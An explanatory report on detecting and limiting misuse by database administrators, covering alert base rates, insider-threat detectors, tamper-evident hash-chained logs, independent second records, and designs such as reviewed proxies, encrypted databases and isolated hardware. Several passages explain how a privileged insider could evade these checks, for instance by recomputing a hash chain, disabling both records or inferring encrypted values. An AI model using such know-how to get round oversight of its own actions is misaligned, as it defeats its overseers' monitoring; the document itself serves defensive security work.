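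A DBA who borrows the payroll program's account is easier to detect, because the program connects from known servers and uses a limited set of commands. The tool can raise an alert if the account connects from a DBA's laptop or runs a command the program never uses. The alert doesn't prove who was at the laptop, but it gives investigators a place to start.

When several DBAs share an administrator account, the company can combine its database activity monitoring (DAM) records with those from its privileged access management (PAM) system. The PAM system records who opened each session, and the DAM tool records which commands the account ran. Matching the two sets of records requires a common session number or accurate clocks. If a DBA bypasses the PAM gateway, the DAM record will show only the shared account name.

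### Databases in the cloud

When a company rents a managed database from a cloud provider, the provider runs the server and much of the engine. The company usually can't install an agent on the server or put a sensor on the provider's internal network. It could route its staff's connections through a gateway and capture commands there, but it would miss anyone who connected another way.

Oracle's *Activity Auditing Overview* describes Data Safe, a cloud service that copies audit records from a customer's database to a separate repository. Customers have to configure this copying and turn it on. Someone whose access is limited to administering the database cannot reach the copies. However, Data Safe can copy only the events that the database's audit rules cause it to record, and each record is at risk until it is copied.

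Renting a database can still reduce a company's insider risk, because its own DBAs often lose access to the server's operating system and the database files. The provider's engineers may have that access instead, and the company has to rely on the provider to log what they do. The company's cloud account administrators may also be able to copy a whole database or change how long logs are kept without running any database commands. Sharp used this kind of access at Ubiquiti to shorten the retention period of certain logs.

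### Five thousand false alerts

Suppose a company records everything its administrators do, and they issue 5 million commands a month, of which 10 are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of malicious commands and wrongly flags only 0.1% of innocent ones. In an average month, it will catch 9.9 of the 10 malicious commands but also raise about 5,000 false alerts, so only about 1 alert in 500 will be real.

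If an analyst spends ten minutes on each alert, checking them all takes more than 800 hours a month, the work of about five full-time people. Analysts who find nothing wrong in hundreds of alerts in a row will probably start to dismiss them quickly, including the real ones.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) argues more generally that attacks are so rare compared with ordinary activity that the false-alarm rate limits how useful a detector can be. In the example, catching every malicious command instead of 99% of them would add one true alert every ten months. To make half the alerts real, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.0002%, or 2 in a million.

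Judging whole sessions instead of individual commands can reduce the number of false alerts. If the same 5 million commands came in 20,000 sessions, the same 0.1% rate would give about 20 false alerts a month, few enough for an analyst to read every alert. Keeping the rate that low may be harder, though, because a session can contain one bad command among hundreds of good ones. An AI model could also do much of the first reading, but it would still need information about which changes somebody had approved.

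### What detectors have achieved

The accuracy of detectors is hard to measure because real attacks are rare and companies seldom admit to them. *Sampling High Throughput Data for Anomaly Detection of Data-Base Activity* (Grushka-Cohen, Sofer and colleagues, 2016) therefore used simulated data in which 1% of observations were anomalies. A simple detector found 57% of the anomalies, and 64% of its alerts were correct.

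Those results imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 0.32% of normal observations. At that rate, it would raise about 16,000 false alerts on the 5 million commands, along with 5 or 6 true ones. At this more realistic frequency of attacks, the share of correct alerts would fall from 64% to less than 0.04%, even though the detector's error rates would be the same.

The best published results come from Google, which tested its own system. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that has looked for insider threats there since 2018. It learns what each employee works on and who normally uses each document, database table or internal website, then flags access that doesn't fit. The researchers mixed simulated attacks with the company's real activity and reported a false-alarm rate as low as 0.0003% for single events. They accept that a rate this low means missing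 more attacks. They also report that the system found several malicious events that nobody had suspected within weeks of its deployment.

The table applies the reported rates to the hypothetical 5 million commands. The tests used different data and counted different things, so the table shows the scale of the problem and is not a ranking.

| Detector | False-alarm rate | False alerts a month | Malicious commands caught, out of 10 |
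|---|---|---|---|
| Typical rate in earlier research, according to Kantchelian and colleagues | About 1% | 50,000 | Varies |
| Simple detector on simulated data | About 0.32% | 16,000 | 5.7 |
| Hypothetical detector | 0.1% | 5,000 | 9.9 |
| Google's Facade, at its best | 0.0003% | 15 | Unknown for these commands |

Fifteen false alerts a month would be easy to handle, but Facade relies on rogue employees behaving differently from others in the same job. It is therefore better suited to catching an engineer who suddenly opens another team's chip designs than a DBA who changes one more salary in a table they maintain every week.

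Facade also ignores some events when several people with similar colleagues use similar resources at about the same time, because they probably have a good business reason. Kantchelian and colleagues argue that this is safe if compromising several people is much harder than compromising one, and note that systems requiring two people's approval rely on the same assumption. The case of the Akhter twins shows that this assumption can fail.

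*Leveraging large language models for SQL behavior-based database intrusion detection* (Shlezinger, Canta and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a small language model trained to recognise which user or job a database command probably came from. The system flags a command that looks more like somebody else's work, or that looks unusual for the right person, which could expose someone using a stolen password. But the researchers, mostly at Huawei, replaced specific values in each command with question marks, so a command that sets a salary to 5,000 looks the same as one that sets it to 50,000. They also assumed that everything in the learning period was normal, so if a DBA was already stealing data by then, the system would learn to treat the theft as normal. They tested the system on data they had generated themselves, so the results are weak evidence of how many false alerts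 a real company would get.

### Narrow rules

A company can avoid much of the alert problem by having someone outside the database team review every direct change to the salary table, rather than only commands that look malicious. This is practical because DBAs rarely need to change salaries directly. If there are 40 such jobs a month, the reviewer can compare each one with its approval. Mogull described tools that help by prompting the DBA for a ticket number and attaching it to every change in the session. If the ticket lists 3,000 payslips and the log shows 3,001 changes, the reviewer can ask about the extra one.

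Rules can cover reading as well. One of Mogull's example rules raises an alert whenever a DBA's query returns more than five rows from a column of credit card numbers. A rule like that might have caught Sullivan years earlier, unless he read customers' records for work so often that colleagues got used to the alerts.

An alert may also arrive too late. Muneeb Akhter deleted a database about every 35 seconds, so if someone had cut his connection ten minutes after the first alert, he would already have deleted about 17. Many tools can block a command before it runs, but Lane found that customers used blocking on only a very small fraction of their databases. This caution makes sense for a general detector, because each of 5,000 false alerts would block legitimate work. It makes much less sense for a rule that requires a second person's approval to delete a live database, because such deletions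 are seldom urgent and can do permanent harm.

### What database monitoring misses

A company may not know where all its sensitive data is. Wheatman (2010) warns in *Ten Database Activities Enterprises Need to Monitor*, a Gartner report republished by IBM, that monitoring may miss data in a table the tool hasn't been set up to watch. Some tools search databases for data such as card numbers to reduce this risk. The same problem arises when developers copy real payroll data into a test database, because each database records only what people do in it directly.

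Wheatman also warns that someone who enters the data centre and uses the machine directly can bypass network and application controls. An agent or the database's own log may still record the commands that person types into the database. Neither will record someone reading a disk or backup on another machine.

None of the three collection methods can record a salary change made by restoring a backup or editing the database's files, although a DAM tool may detect a restart or a gap in the traffic. Restoring a whole server to an earlier state, as Schulte did, can also erase an agent's local records. Copies already sent to another machine would survive, and a reviewer might notice that they describe events missing from the restored server.

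## Can a log expose tampering and missing entries?

An investigator can check whether anyone has changed a log by comparing it with a copy on another machine, but the copy takes up as much space as the log itself. With a tamper-evident log, anyone who holds an independent check value, often only 64 characters long, can detect later changes to the entries. This gives good evidence of integrity, but it can't reveal an action that was never logged. Finding such an action requires a second record of the same events.

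### A chain of three entries

A hash function turns data of any length into a fixed-length fingerprint, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one letter of the input produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the input from the hash or to find two inputs with the same hash.

In a hash chain, each entry's hash depends on the entry and on the previous hash. A toy version, simple enough to check by hand, multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the salary in the new entry and keeps the last three digits. Suppose a payroll log records three changes, which set salaries to 4,310, 5,250 and 3,875. The first entry has no previous hash, so its hash is the last three digits of its salary, 310. The second is 310 × 31 + 5,250 = 14,860, which gives 860. The third is 860 × 31 + 3,875 = 30,535,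 which gives 535.

Suppose a DBA changes the second entry from 5,250 to 4,120 to hide a friend's raise. The hash for that entry should now be 730, but the log still contains 860. If the DBA replaces the 860 with 730, the second entry passes the check, but the third fails because its hash should now be 505.

| Entry | Original log | DBA alters the salary | DBA also alters its hash | DBA recomputes the rest |
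|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,310; hash 310 | 4,310; hash 310 | 4,310; hash 310 | 4,310; hash 310 |
| 2 | 5,250; hash 860 | 4,120; hash 860 | 4,120; hash 730 | 4,120; hash 730 |
| 3 | 3,875; hash 535 | 3,875; hash 535 | 3,875; hash 535 | 3,875; hash 505 |
| Where the check fails | Nowhere | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Nowhere |

(The toy function is much too weak for real use. A salary of 6,250 in the second entry would also give 860, so that change would pass the check.)

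A DBA who can write to the log can alter an entry and recompute every hash from there onwards, producing a valid chain. Deleting the third entry is even easier, because the first two already form a valid chain. Either change can be detected only if someone else has kept the original entry count (three) and final hash (535) where the DBA can't reach them.

In *BioFirewall*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) acknowledge this weakness in their own software, which screens plans for editing genomes. One administrator controls both the log and the program that verifies it in the released version, so they accept that the log's hash chain can detect accidents and tampering by people without special rights, "but not a privileged rewrite". The software can mix a secret key into the chain, which prevents forgery by someone who can write to the log but doesn't have the key. It can also check the log against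 a final hash and an entry count held by a second party, but whoever installs the software has to arrange that.

The outside value must also be recent. If a company sends its latest hash to an auditor only at midnight, a DBA can alter a 10 am entry at 4 pm and recompute the chain before the auditor receives a hash covering that entry. Sending the hash every minute reduces that window to a minute. This takes little bandwidth because the hash is the same size however many entries it covers.

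### Keys that the machine destroys

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, protected entries made between such check-ins. Their conference paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, describes the steps. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere start with the same secret key. For each entry, the logging machine uses the current key to compute an authentication code over the chain's latest hash. It then hashes the key to make the next key and destroys the old one.

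An intruder who takes over after the 500th entry will find key 501 but can't compute the first 500 keys from it, a property cryptographers call forward security. The intruder can delete old entries but can't forge replacements. The trusted machine still has the first key, so it can compute all the others and will discover the damage when it next receives the log. The scheme also encrypts each entry, so the intruder can't find out whether the log recorded the break-in.

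Schneier and Kelsey noted that once intruders control the machine, they can make it log whatever they want, and that no cryptography can prevent someone from deleting entries. Preventing deletion requires write-once discs or a paper printout. They also noted that if the two machines have a fast, reliable connection, the logging machine can simply send every entry to the trusted one as it happens. Most company databases have such a connection, so the scheme is more useful for devices that are often offline, such as the electronic wallets in the original paper.

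Kelsey later repeated the main caveat, that these logs work only if the logging machine "is honest when the logs are written", in a message reproduced on a cryptography mailing list (Travis H., 2006, *Interesting bit of a quote*). That is a reasonable assumption about outsiders, so someone who breaks in on Thursday can't rewrite Wednesday's entries. But a server administrator may have controlled the machine since before the first entry, and could have copied the early keys before the machine destroyed them. The scheme protects better against a DBA who has no rights over the operating system, or an administrator who decides to alter entries only after they are written.

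The paper also suggests having several machines record one another's latest hashes. Rewriting one log would then require rewriting the others, which is much harder if different people run them.

### A notary for the database

Snodgrass, Yao and Collberg (2004), in *Tamper Detection in Audit Logs*, applied hashing to the database itself. Their design keeps every old version of a row. When someone changes a salary, the database marks the old row with the time it stopped being current and adds a new one, so the table serves as its own audit log. The researchers assumed that an attacker might control everything at the site, including the hardware, operating system and database. They also had in mind the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, in which outside auditors helped falsify the record.

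The first version hashed every changed row and sent the hash to an outside notarisation service, which returned a receipt. This was secure but impractical, because one transaction can change thousands of rows and the service charges for each document. The next version therefore hashed all the rows in a transaction together, linked the transactions in a chain and notarised only the latest hash, for example once a day. To check the database, a separate program reads the whole history, recomputes the chain and checks with the notary whether the results match.

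They tested this on a simulated bank with 4 million accounts. Hashing added between 9% and 16% to the running time, with almost no extra disk activity. In a separate test, checking the log took less than 1% of the time needed to create it. The computer was an ordinary one for 2004, but the percentages come from running the same machine with and without hashing, so they may still be a fair guide. The slowdown from hashing is well above the 3–5% that Mogull says DBAs would accept from a monitoring agent.

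This method would expose the altered backup in the payroll example if the notary already held a hash covering the original salary, because the restored table would no longer match it. It would expose direct edits to the database's files in the same way. But if a DBA raises a salary with an ordinary command, the database adds the new row to the chain like any other. The history will then contain a permanent record of the raise, but the check will pass even if nobody approved it, because the check only tests whether the history has been altered.

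Notarising once a day also means a failed check shows only which day's data was corrupted. In *Forensic Analysis of Database Tampering*, Pavlou and Snodgrass later developed four methods for narrowing down when the tampering happened and which data it affected.

### Proving one entry among millions

Suppose an auditor has only the latest hash and wants to confirm that an entry from last March is still in the log. If the hashes form a chain, the auditor needs every hash from March to the present. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) arranges the hashes in a tree instead.

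For a log with eight entries, the logging program hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs to make four hashes, pairs those to make two, and combines the two into a single "root" hash, which the auditor keeps. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the program sends the auditor the entry along with the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The auditor hashes entry 3 and combines the result with each of these hashes in turn. If the final hash matches the root, the entry is genuine.

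Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries (about 2^20) needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. A proof that must also link the entry to a later version of the log can need up to twice as many. For a log of 80 million entries, Crosby and Wallach measured an average proof of about 3 kilobytes, where a chain would have needed about 800 megabytes.

The same structure can prove that this month's log contains all of last month's, unchanged, without sending the auditor either log. A dishonest operator could keep two versions of the log and show each to a different auditor. The auditors can catch this by comparing the roots they received, if at least one of them is honest.

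On one processor core, the prototype added 1,750 entries a second. Digital signatures took up 83% of the processing time, and without them the rate would have been about 10,500 a second. Either rate was ample for thirteen of the university's servers, which together produced only about ten entries a second, but neither would be enough for a database that handles hundreds of thousands of transactions a second. Storage was a bigger burden, since the tree took up 13.6 gigabytes, almost as much as the 14 gigabytes of entries it protected.

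Crosby and Wallach also found a way to tell a routine purge from one that hides something, which is hard with Oracle's audit trail. In a tree-structured log, the operator can label entries as they arrive and later prove that it removed only those whose labels permitted it. In one test, the program discarded 98% of entries and could still account for all the deletions. However, somebody has to ask for that proof, because an operator who knows that nobody will ever check a particular version of the log can tamper with that version undetected.

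### Microsoft's ledger and the check that customers skip

Companies can now buy a database with these protections built in. Microsoft's white paper *SQL ledger* (2021) describes a feature of its cloud database that is also available in SQL Server 2022 and later. Microsoft says the feature helps protect data from any high-privileged user, including DBAs. The database hashes each transaction and links the results into blocks. The hash of the latest block, called the digest, represents the state of all the protected tables at that moment. Customers can store digests outside the database in storage that does not allow changes, then later run a procedure that recalculates the hashes and compares them with the stored digests.

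Vanhove (2026) reports in *Why ledger verification is non-negotiable*, a post on Microsoft's blog, that many customers set up the protected tables but never run the verification procedure. Without it, nobody would learn that a DBA had altered the history. Vanhove doesn't say how many customers skip it, but a vendor has little reason to invent a complaint about its own product.

The verification procedure runs inside the database, so a company that asks its DBA to run it and report the result is still relying on the DBA's word. An auditor could instead run it on a copy of the database on another machine, much as Snodgrass and colleagues proposed, using digests that the DBA has never been able to change.

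### The entry that nobody wrote

Another approach is to give several parties a copy of the log. *Secure and Transparent Audit Logs with BlockAudit* (Ahmad, Saad and Mohaisen, 2019) describes keeping the log in a blockchain, a hash chain that a group of computers copy among themselves and extend only by agreement. To alter an old entry, a DBA would have to change most of the copies. The copies don't help if an intruder stops the database from producing log entries at all, an attack the paper also describes.

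None of the methods so far, including hash chains, can detect a missing entry if it was never written. A log that someone switched off for ten minutes can still pass every check. Crosby and Wallach assume that programs send events to the log correctly.

Numbering the entries, as Horizon's audit store did, reveals a missing action only if that action had already received a number. The database could also write a routine entry to the log every minute, so that a reviewer could see when logging stopped. This would expose a complete shutdown of logging, but not a rule that excludes one table or one user.

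An investigator therefore has to compare the log with some other trace of the same actions. For changes, the obvious trace is the data itself. If the last log entry for an employee shows a salary of 4,000 and the table now contains 5,000, either somebody changed the salary without leaving an entry or the entry was later lost or removed.

*Verity* (Srivastava, Atre and colleagues, 2019) automated this comparison with software that sits between users and the database. When a user makes a change through the software, it stores a hash of the new row on a blockchain whose members are not all DBAs. When someone later queries that row, the software hashes it again and compares the two hashes. If a DBA has changed the row by another route, the hashes differ and the software warns the user. It also stores the number of rows in each table. In tests, the extra work per row returned was constant.

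The warning comes only when somebody next looks at the row, which for one employee's salary might be payday. Because the blockchain holds only hashes, the software can show that the row is wrong but can't recover the right figure. It also has to start from unaltered data, and it can't detect a DBA who reads a table without changing it.

### Traces in storage and memory

When someone deletes a row, the database usually marks the space as free and doesn't overwrite it until the space is needed, so traces of the deleted data often remain in storage. In 2017 Wagner and colleagues proposed comparing these traces with the audit log. If the log contains commands that deleted two employees' records but storage contains remnants of three deleted records, the log may be missing an entry.

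The comparison works best soon after the event, before new data overwrites the remnants. It also depends on how specific the logged commands are. If a logged command deleted everyone in a department of 200 people, an unlogged deletion of someone in that department would appear to match it.

Reading leaves the stored rows unchanged, but the database has to load them into memory. *MemTraceDB* (Nissan, 2025) reports a later finding by Wagner and colleagues that different kinds of query leave distinct patterns there. Searching a whole table, for example, leaves a different pattern from using an index. These patterns can reveal a query even when the log has no entry for it.

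Nissan's own tool goes further and recovers the text of commands from a snapshot of the memory used by MySQL, a widely used database. It collects each user's connection details, up to ten of their latest commands, and a longer list of all users' commands in order. It then combines these into a timeline for each user, separating the commands they definitely ran from those they may have run. The snapshot took about 20 seconds and the analysis another 26.

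Nissan ran as many as 18,000 automatically generated commands on a test database of about 61 million rows to find out how much the tool could recover. The longer list held about 9,997 commands. Once it was full, each new command overwrote the previous one in a single slot and the older entries stayed, so the newest activity was lost first. In one test, a user called Alice ran 9,950 commands and then Bob ran 100, but the list had room for only about 48 of Bob's.

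For ten users who each run three commands a minute, Nissan calculates that an investigator would need to take a snapshot every 333 minutes. A database handling 1,000 commands a second would fill the list in ten seconds, half the time it takes to make one snapshot.

The tool was also poor at showing who had done what. When Alice and Bob took turns running sessions of 1,000 commands, two sessions each, it listed all 4,000 commands as possibly Bob's. It did better when 30 users ran ten commands each at the same time, identifying all 300 because each user's recent commands were still in memory. With 100 users, the server almost crashed and the snapshot was unusable. Even a perfect version could not distinguish between clerks who share the payroll program's service account.

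Nissan measured how much the tool could recover. The paper doesn't report how often the tool caught unlogged commands or raised false alarms, and none of the experiments compared the timeline with an altered log. The contents of memory are also lost when the server restarts. The tool could help an investigator who reaches a small database soon after an incident, but it can't replace a continuous second record. Someone other than the suspect also has to take the snapshot, and on many servers only administrators can do so.

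### Two records need two administrators

A DAM tool could provide a continuous second record. Suppose the database's own log misses 5% of actions and the DAM tool misses 10%. If the failures are independent, 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of actions are missing from both records, or 50 in every 10,000. If the failures overlap as much as possible, the DAM tool records none of the actions that the log misses, so 5% are missing from both, or 500 in every 10,000.

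| Out of 10,000 actions | Independent failures | Coinciding failures |
|---|---|---|
| In both records | 8,550 | 9,000 |
| Only in the database's log | 950 | 500 |
| Only in the DAM record | 450 | 0 |
| In neither | 50 | 500 |

A company that compared its two records would see the first three rows but not the last. The coinciding records would look better because they disagree about only 500 actions instead of 1,400, but ten times as many actions are missing from both.

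The last row can be estimated with a standard method that ecologists use to count fish in a lake. The method multiplies the number of actions in one record by the number in the other, then divides by the number in both. With independent failures, this gives 9,500 × 9,000 / 8,550 = 10,000, which is correct. With coinciding failures, it gives 9,500 × 9,000 / 9,000 = 9,500, which is the number of actions the company already knows about, so the estimated number missing would be zero when the true number is 500.

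Most failures in practice have a mixture of causes. Suppose that an administrator disables both records for 1% of actions and that the remaining failures are independent. With the same overall rates of 5% and 10%, both records then miss about 1.4% of actions, and the administrator deliberately hid nearly three-quarters of those. An average failure rate is therefore a poor guide to how well a record will catch a dishonest insider, because someone who controls both records can hide any action, however rarely the records fail by accident.

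The second record therefore needs a different administrator, for the same reason that a DBA should not have custody of the log. *Scalar DL* describes a product that Yamada and Nemoto built to meet this condition for their company, Scalar. The product manages two copies of a database under separate administrators and can detect faults, including malicious ones, as long as at least one copy is free of them. In their tests, it handled 3.5 to 10.6 times as many transactions as an earlier system of the same kind.

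Two records can miss the same entries even when separate administrators keep them. A network fault could interrupt both, or both teams might overlook the same new database. But these failures don't depend on what a DBA wants to hide, and a company can look for them by running harmless test commands and checking that each one appears in both records.

The two administrators also have to be separate at every layer. If both records are in one cloud account, that account's administrator may be able to delete both, even if different teams read them.

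## Can the administrator's access be removed instead of watched?

Two separately run records make it harder for a DBA to hide a salary change, but the DBA can still make the change. Some organisations have tried to remove that ability. Google makes most of its engineers work through reviewed programs instead of typing commands on live machines. Encrypted databases keep the decryption keys from their administrators. Apple and some cloud providers process data on machines that their administrators can't see inside. Each design reduces what one administrator can do alone, but somebody still has to write the software, hold the keys or make the chips.

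### Reviewed programs instead of typed commands

Google's engineers used to administer its machines through SSH, a tool that opens a command line on a remote computer. The company first tried to monitor them by logging their commands and searching the logs for malicious behaviour, and later removed most of their SSH access. In *How Google protects its production services*, Google (2024) calls such detection "inherently reactive and vulnerable to evasion and obfuscation".

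The rule behind this is called Zero Touch Prod ("prod" means production, the live systems customers use). Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020) gives three acceptable ways to change production: automation makes the change, software checks it beforehand, or an engineer uses an audited break-glass procedure.

Suppose the payroll company adopts the same rule, and a DBA wants to delete an old database. The DBA sends the command to a "safe proxy", a server that runs commands on engineers' behalf. The proxy logs the request and checks whether company policy allows this DBA to make it. Because deletion is risky, the proxy waits for an authorised colleague to approve the request before it runs the command and returns the result. Except in emergencies, the database server accepts administrative commands only from the proxy.

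The proxy is in effect an application for administrators, with its own audit trail. That trail is probably complete, because the DBA has no ordinary way around the proxy. A proxy can also limit how fast people make changes. If Opexus had used a proxy that allowed one deletion an hour, Muneeb Akhter could have deleted only one database in the time he took to delete about 96.

Google's engineers justified the system mainly by the accidents it would prevent. In *Zero Touch Prod*, a set of conference slides, Czapiński and Wolafka (2019) assume that each engineer has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake that causes a major outage. In a team of 14, the chance that at least one engineer makes one is 1 − 0.999^14, or about 1.4%. Across 100 such teams, the chance is just over 75%.

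Google estimates that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or reduced about 13% of outages. Engineers decided which kinds of outage were in scope, applied their criteria to a sample of post-outage reports, and extrapolated. The slides give 13% as a share of the outages in scope, while the book gives it as a share of all the outages Google evaluated. If the slides are right and many outages were out of scope, the share of all outages is smaller than 13%. The figure also doesn't measure how often insiders abused their access. A company that trusts its administrators might still adopt the system, since according to the slides the savings from fewer outages were well above the cost of adopting it.

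Removing direct access need not disrupt planned work much. To correct the 3,000 payslips, a DBA would write a short program, have a colleague review it, and try it on ten payslips before running it on the rest. Unfamiliar faults are harder to deal with, because the engineer can't log in and look around. Google lets engineers run commands that nobody foresaw if a colleague approves them. If the proxy fails, engineers ask for temporary membership of the groups that have direct access.

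Google has not removed access completely. In June 2024, a few low-level infrastructure teams could still open a shell with a colleague's approval. Another route needed no approval, in case staff locked themselves out. Google keeps the keys for that route offline in tamper-resistant hardware and records everything anyone does with them. Its Cloud SQL and Spanner databases have the strictest controls. However, some experimental programs run without mandatory code review because review would slow them down, and this exception could matter for AI research.

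### Keeping the keys from the database

Encrypting a database's disks doesn't stop its DBA from reading the data, because the engine decrypts it to answer queries. In 2011 Popa, Redfield and colleagues presented *CryptDB*, which they designed partly to protect data from "curious or malicious administrators". A proxy between the application and the database holds the keys. It encrypts values such as salaries before the database stores them and also encrypts the values in each query, so the engine can match the two without decrypting either. The DBA can still make backups but sees only encrypted values in the tables.

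However, the engine can search encrypted data only if the encryption reveals something about it. To find everyone in pay grade 3, the engine must match equal values, so CryptDB uses deterministic encryption, which always turns the same value into the same code. To find everyone who earns over 5,000, CryptDB uses order-preserving encryption, which gives larger numbers larger codes. CryptDB wraps these weaker schemes in stronger ones and removes the outer layers when a query requires it. Microsoft's Always Encrypted, a feature of its SQL Server database, used deterministic but not order-preserving encryption when researchers examined such systems in 2015.

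Suppose a company has 1,000 employees in four pay grades of 600, 250, 110 and 40 people. Under deterministic encryption, the grade column contains four codes that appear 600, 250, 110 and 40 times. A DBA who knows roughly how many people are in each grade can work out everybody's grade without a key. If the salary column uses order-preserving encryption and the DBA knows that one colleague earns 4,000 and another 4,200, the DBA can infer that everyone whose code lies between theirs earns between those amounts.

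In *Inference Attacks on Property-Preserving Encrypted Databases* (2015), Naveed, Kamara and Wright tested such attacks by encrypting real patient data from US hospitals and trying to recover it using public statistics. Counting how often each code appeared revealed every patient's mortality risk, and whether the patient had died, in at least 99% of the 200 largest hospitals. An attack on order-preserving encryption recovered the age and length of stay of at least 80% of patients in at least 95% of those hospitals. The researchers did not use information from queries, so a DBA who also watched queries might recover more. They expected personnel databases to be at least as vulnerable but did not test any.

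Developers of encrypted databases objected that the researchers had attacked set-ups nobody recommended, as Leyden (2015) reported in *Row over lab work versus real-world installations*. The objection has some force, because the tests assumed that earlier queries had already reduced the columns to weaker layers of encryption, and a column like mortality risk has only a few possible values. Exact salaries are harder to recover by counting, because many employees have a salary nobody else shares.

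Encrypting the most sensitive columns more strongly gives limited protection if related columns are still weakly encrypted. In *The Tao of Inference in Privacy-Protected Databases*, Bindschaedler, Grubbs and colleagues (2018) used weakly encrypted columns to infer the contents of strongly encrypted ones. When their method inferred that a hospital patient had a mental health or substance abuse condition, it was right 97% of the time. A DBA who had worked out each employee's grade and department could similarly make a good guess at their salary.

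*Why Your Encrypted Database Is Not Secure*, by Grubbs, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017), identifies another leak. A copy of a real database taken at one moment contains information about past queries, although many security claims for encrypted databases assume that an attacker with such a copy gets only the encrypted tables. The Morning Paper's summary, *Why your encrypted database is not secure* (2017), points to logs, diagnostic tables and caches. Traces like these, which help investigators find out what a DBA did, can also help a DBA work out what the encrypted data means.

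Even if encryption kept the data perfectly secret, it would not protect it from damage. A DBA without keys can still delete a table or restore an old backup. Unless the system ties each encrypted value to its row, the DBA might also be able to copy a director's encrypted salary into a friend's record. Encryption would not have prevented the damage to the databases at Opexus, though it could have stopped Sullivan from selling bank details if his job had not also given him the keys.

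The DBA also loses the ability to make some useful repairs. Nobody can check and correct 3,000 overtime figures without reading them, so the work passes to someone who can use the application, and the application's administrators become the people to worry about. CryptDB can tie keys to users' passwords, so the system can decrypt a record only while someone entitled to see it is logged in. This works better for a message between two people than for an overnight payroll run, when no entitled user may be logged in.

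### Isolated hardware and remote proof

Newer designs let the server decrypt the data, but only inside a trusted execution environment, where its administrators can't see it. This is an isolated part of the computer whose memory the processor protects from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. Before sending data, a client requests remote attestation, in which the chip signs a statement that includes a hash of the software running in the isolated area. The client sends the data only if this hash matches that of the version it expects.

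Database designers can put the whole engine in the isolated area, but then DBAs either have a way in or can't do much of their work. Designers can instead isolate only the operations that need decrypted data, such as comparing two salaries, and leave the rest of the engine to the DBA. But a DBA can then work out the values by running those operations repeatedly.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tried to solve this problem in *Encrypted Databases Made Secure Yet Maintainable*. Their system, HEDB, blocked this kind of misuse and still supported common maintenance tasks. It added about 6% to running time and 9% to storage. But DBAs could not rewrite a slow query, because the new version might use the protected operations in ways that were new to the system. *SARAs* (2025) later described how DBAs could compromise about 1.4 million HEDB records in less than three minutes.

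Apple has gone furthest in removing its own staff's access. Its Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles requests from iPhones and other devices that need a larger AI model than the device can run. Its design rules include "no privileged runtime access", meaning staff must have no way to bypass the privacy protections, even to fix an outage. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's description of the system, explains that limits on emergency access are very hard to enforce while someone is using it. For example, an administrator who backs up a live server during an outage could accidentally copy users' data.

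Apple therefore left remote shells, debugging tools and general-purpose logging out of its servers. Its engineers receive only the kinds of measurements and log entries that reviewers have approved in advance. Each server runs only software that Apple has signed, and users' devices send data only to servers that prove they are running a version listed in a public, append-only log. This log is tamper-evident, like those that could protect an audit trail, but it records Apple's software releases, not its administrators' actions.

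Much of this would be harder for a payroll database. Private Cloud Compute deletes each request after answering it, so a server that fails can restart without recovering any data. A payroll database has to keep its records for years and restore them after a crash, and somebody has to control the keys to the backups.

Isolated hardware has weaknesses too. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, a 2026 post about running the service in Google's data centres, says that Apple does not rely on such hardware alone to protect against attackers with privileged access. One reason it gives is side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing.

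### Cloud providers that lock out their own staff

A company that rents its servers also has to worry about the provider's administrators. Amazon Web Services (AWS) says that nobody can log in to the machines beneath its main rented servers or read customers' data in their memory. Staff maintain the machines through a fixed set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customer data. Because of this restriction, AWS sometimes can't diagnose a subtle fault where it occurs and has to work with the customer, at the customer's request, to reproduce it on separate hardware.

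AWS engineer Liguori says in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that the security firm NCC Group found no gaps in the design that would undermine these claims. AWS commissioned the work, which Redford (2023) of NCC Group describes in *Public Report* as an architecture review. Such a review can find a flaw in the design, but it can't show that every server matches the design.

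AWS's design also does not restrict the customer's own DBA, who can still log in to the rented server and change a salary. Liguori notes that AWS offers separate isolated environments for customers who want to protect data from their own operators.

Other providers retain access but let the customer control it. Under Microsoft's Customer Lockbox and Google's Access Approval, a support engineer who needs to see a customer's data sends a request, which the customer can refuse. This separates duties across two companies, so a dishonest engineer would have to deceive someone outside the provider. But if the system is down, the customer has a strong incentive to approve the request quickly, whether or not anyone there understands it. The customer also can't refuse access that the provider doesn't disclose.

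### Who can still change the software

An administrator who can't open the payroll table might be able to change a program that can. Changing the program could be worse than typing a command, because one altered line could copy every salary each night until somebody noticed. The table shows who can change such a program under each design, and who could still expose or alter the data.

| Design | Who can change the software | Who could still misuse the data |
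|---|---|---|
| Google's reviewed automation | Engineers, with a colleague's approval | A dishonest engineer with a careless or willing approver; holders of the lockout keys |
| Encrypted database | Developers of the application and the encryption proxy | Whoever controls the keys; the DBA, by inference or by damaging data |
| Apple's isolated servers | Apple's developers, if Apple signs the release | Apple as a company; makers of the hardware |
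| AWS's closed machines | AWS's developers, through a service that deploys only tested and signed software | AWS as a company; the customer's own administrators |
| Customer-approved support | The provider's developers | An engineer whose request the customer misjudges; staff who can avoid the approval system |

Code review has the same weaknesses as other forms of approval, but reviewers usually have more time than someone approving a DBA's commands in the middle of an outage, and the code remains available for others to examine later. Apple goes further by publishing its software for outsiders to inspect. But it allows itself up to 90 days to do so after listing a release in the public log, so a harmful version could run for weeks before anyone outside Apple could read it.

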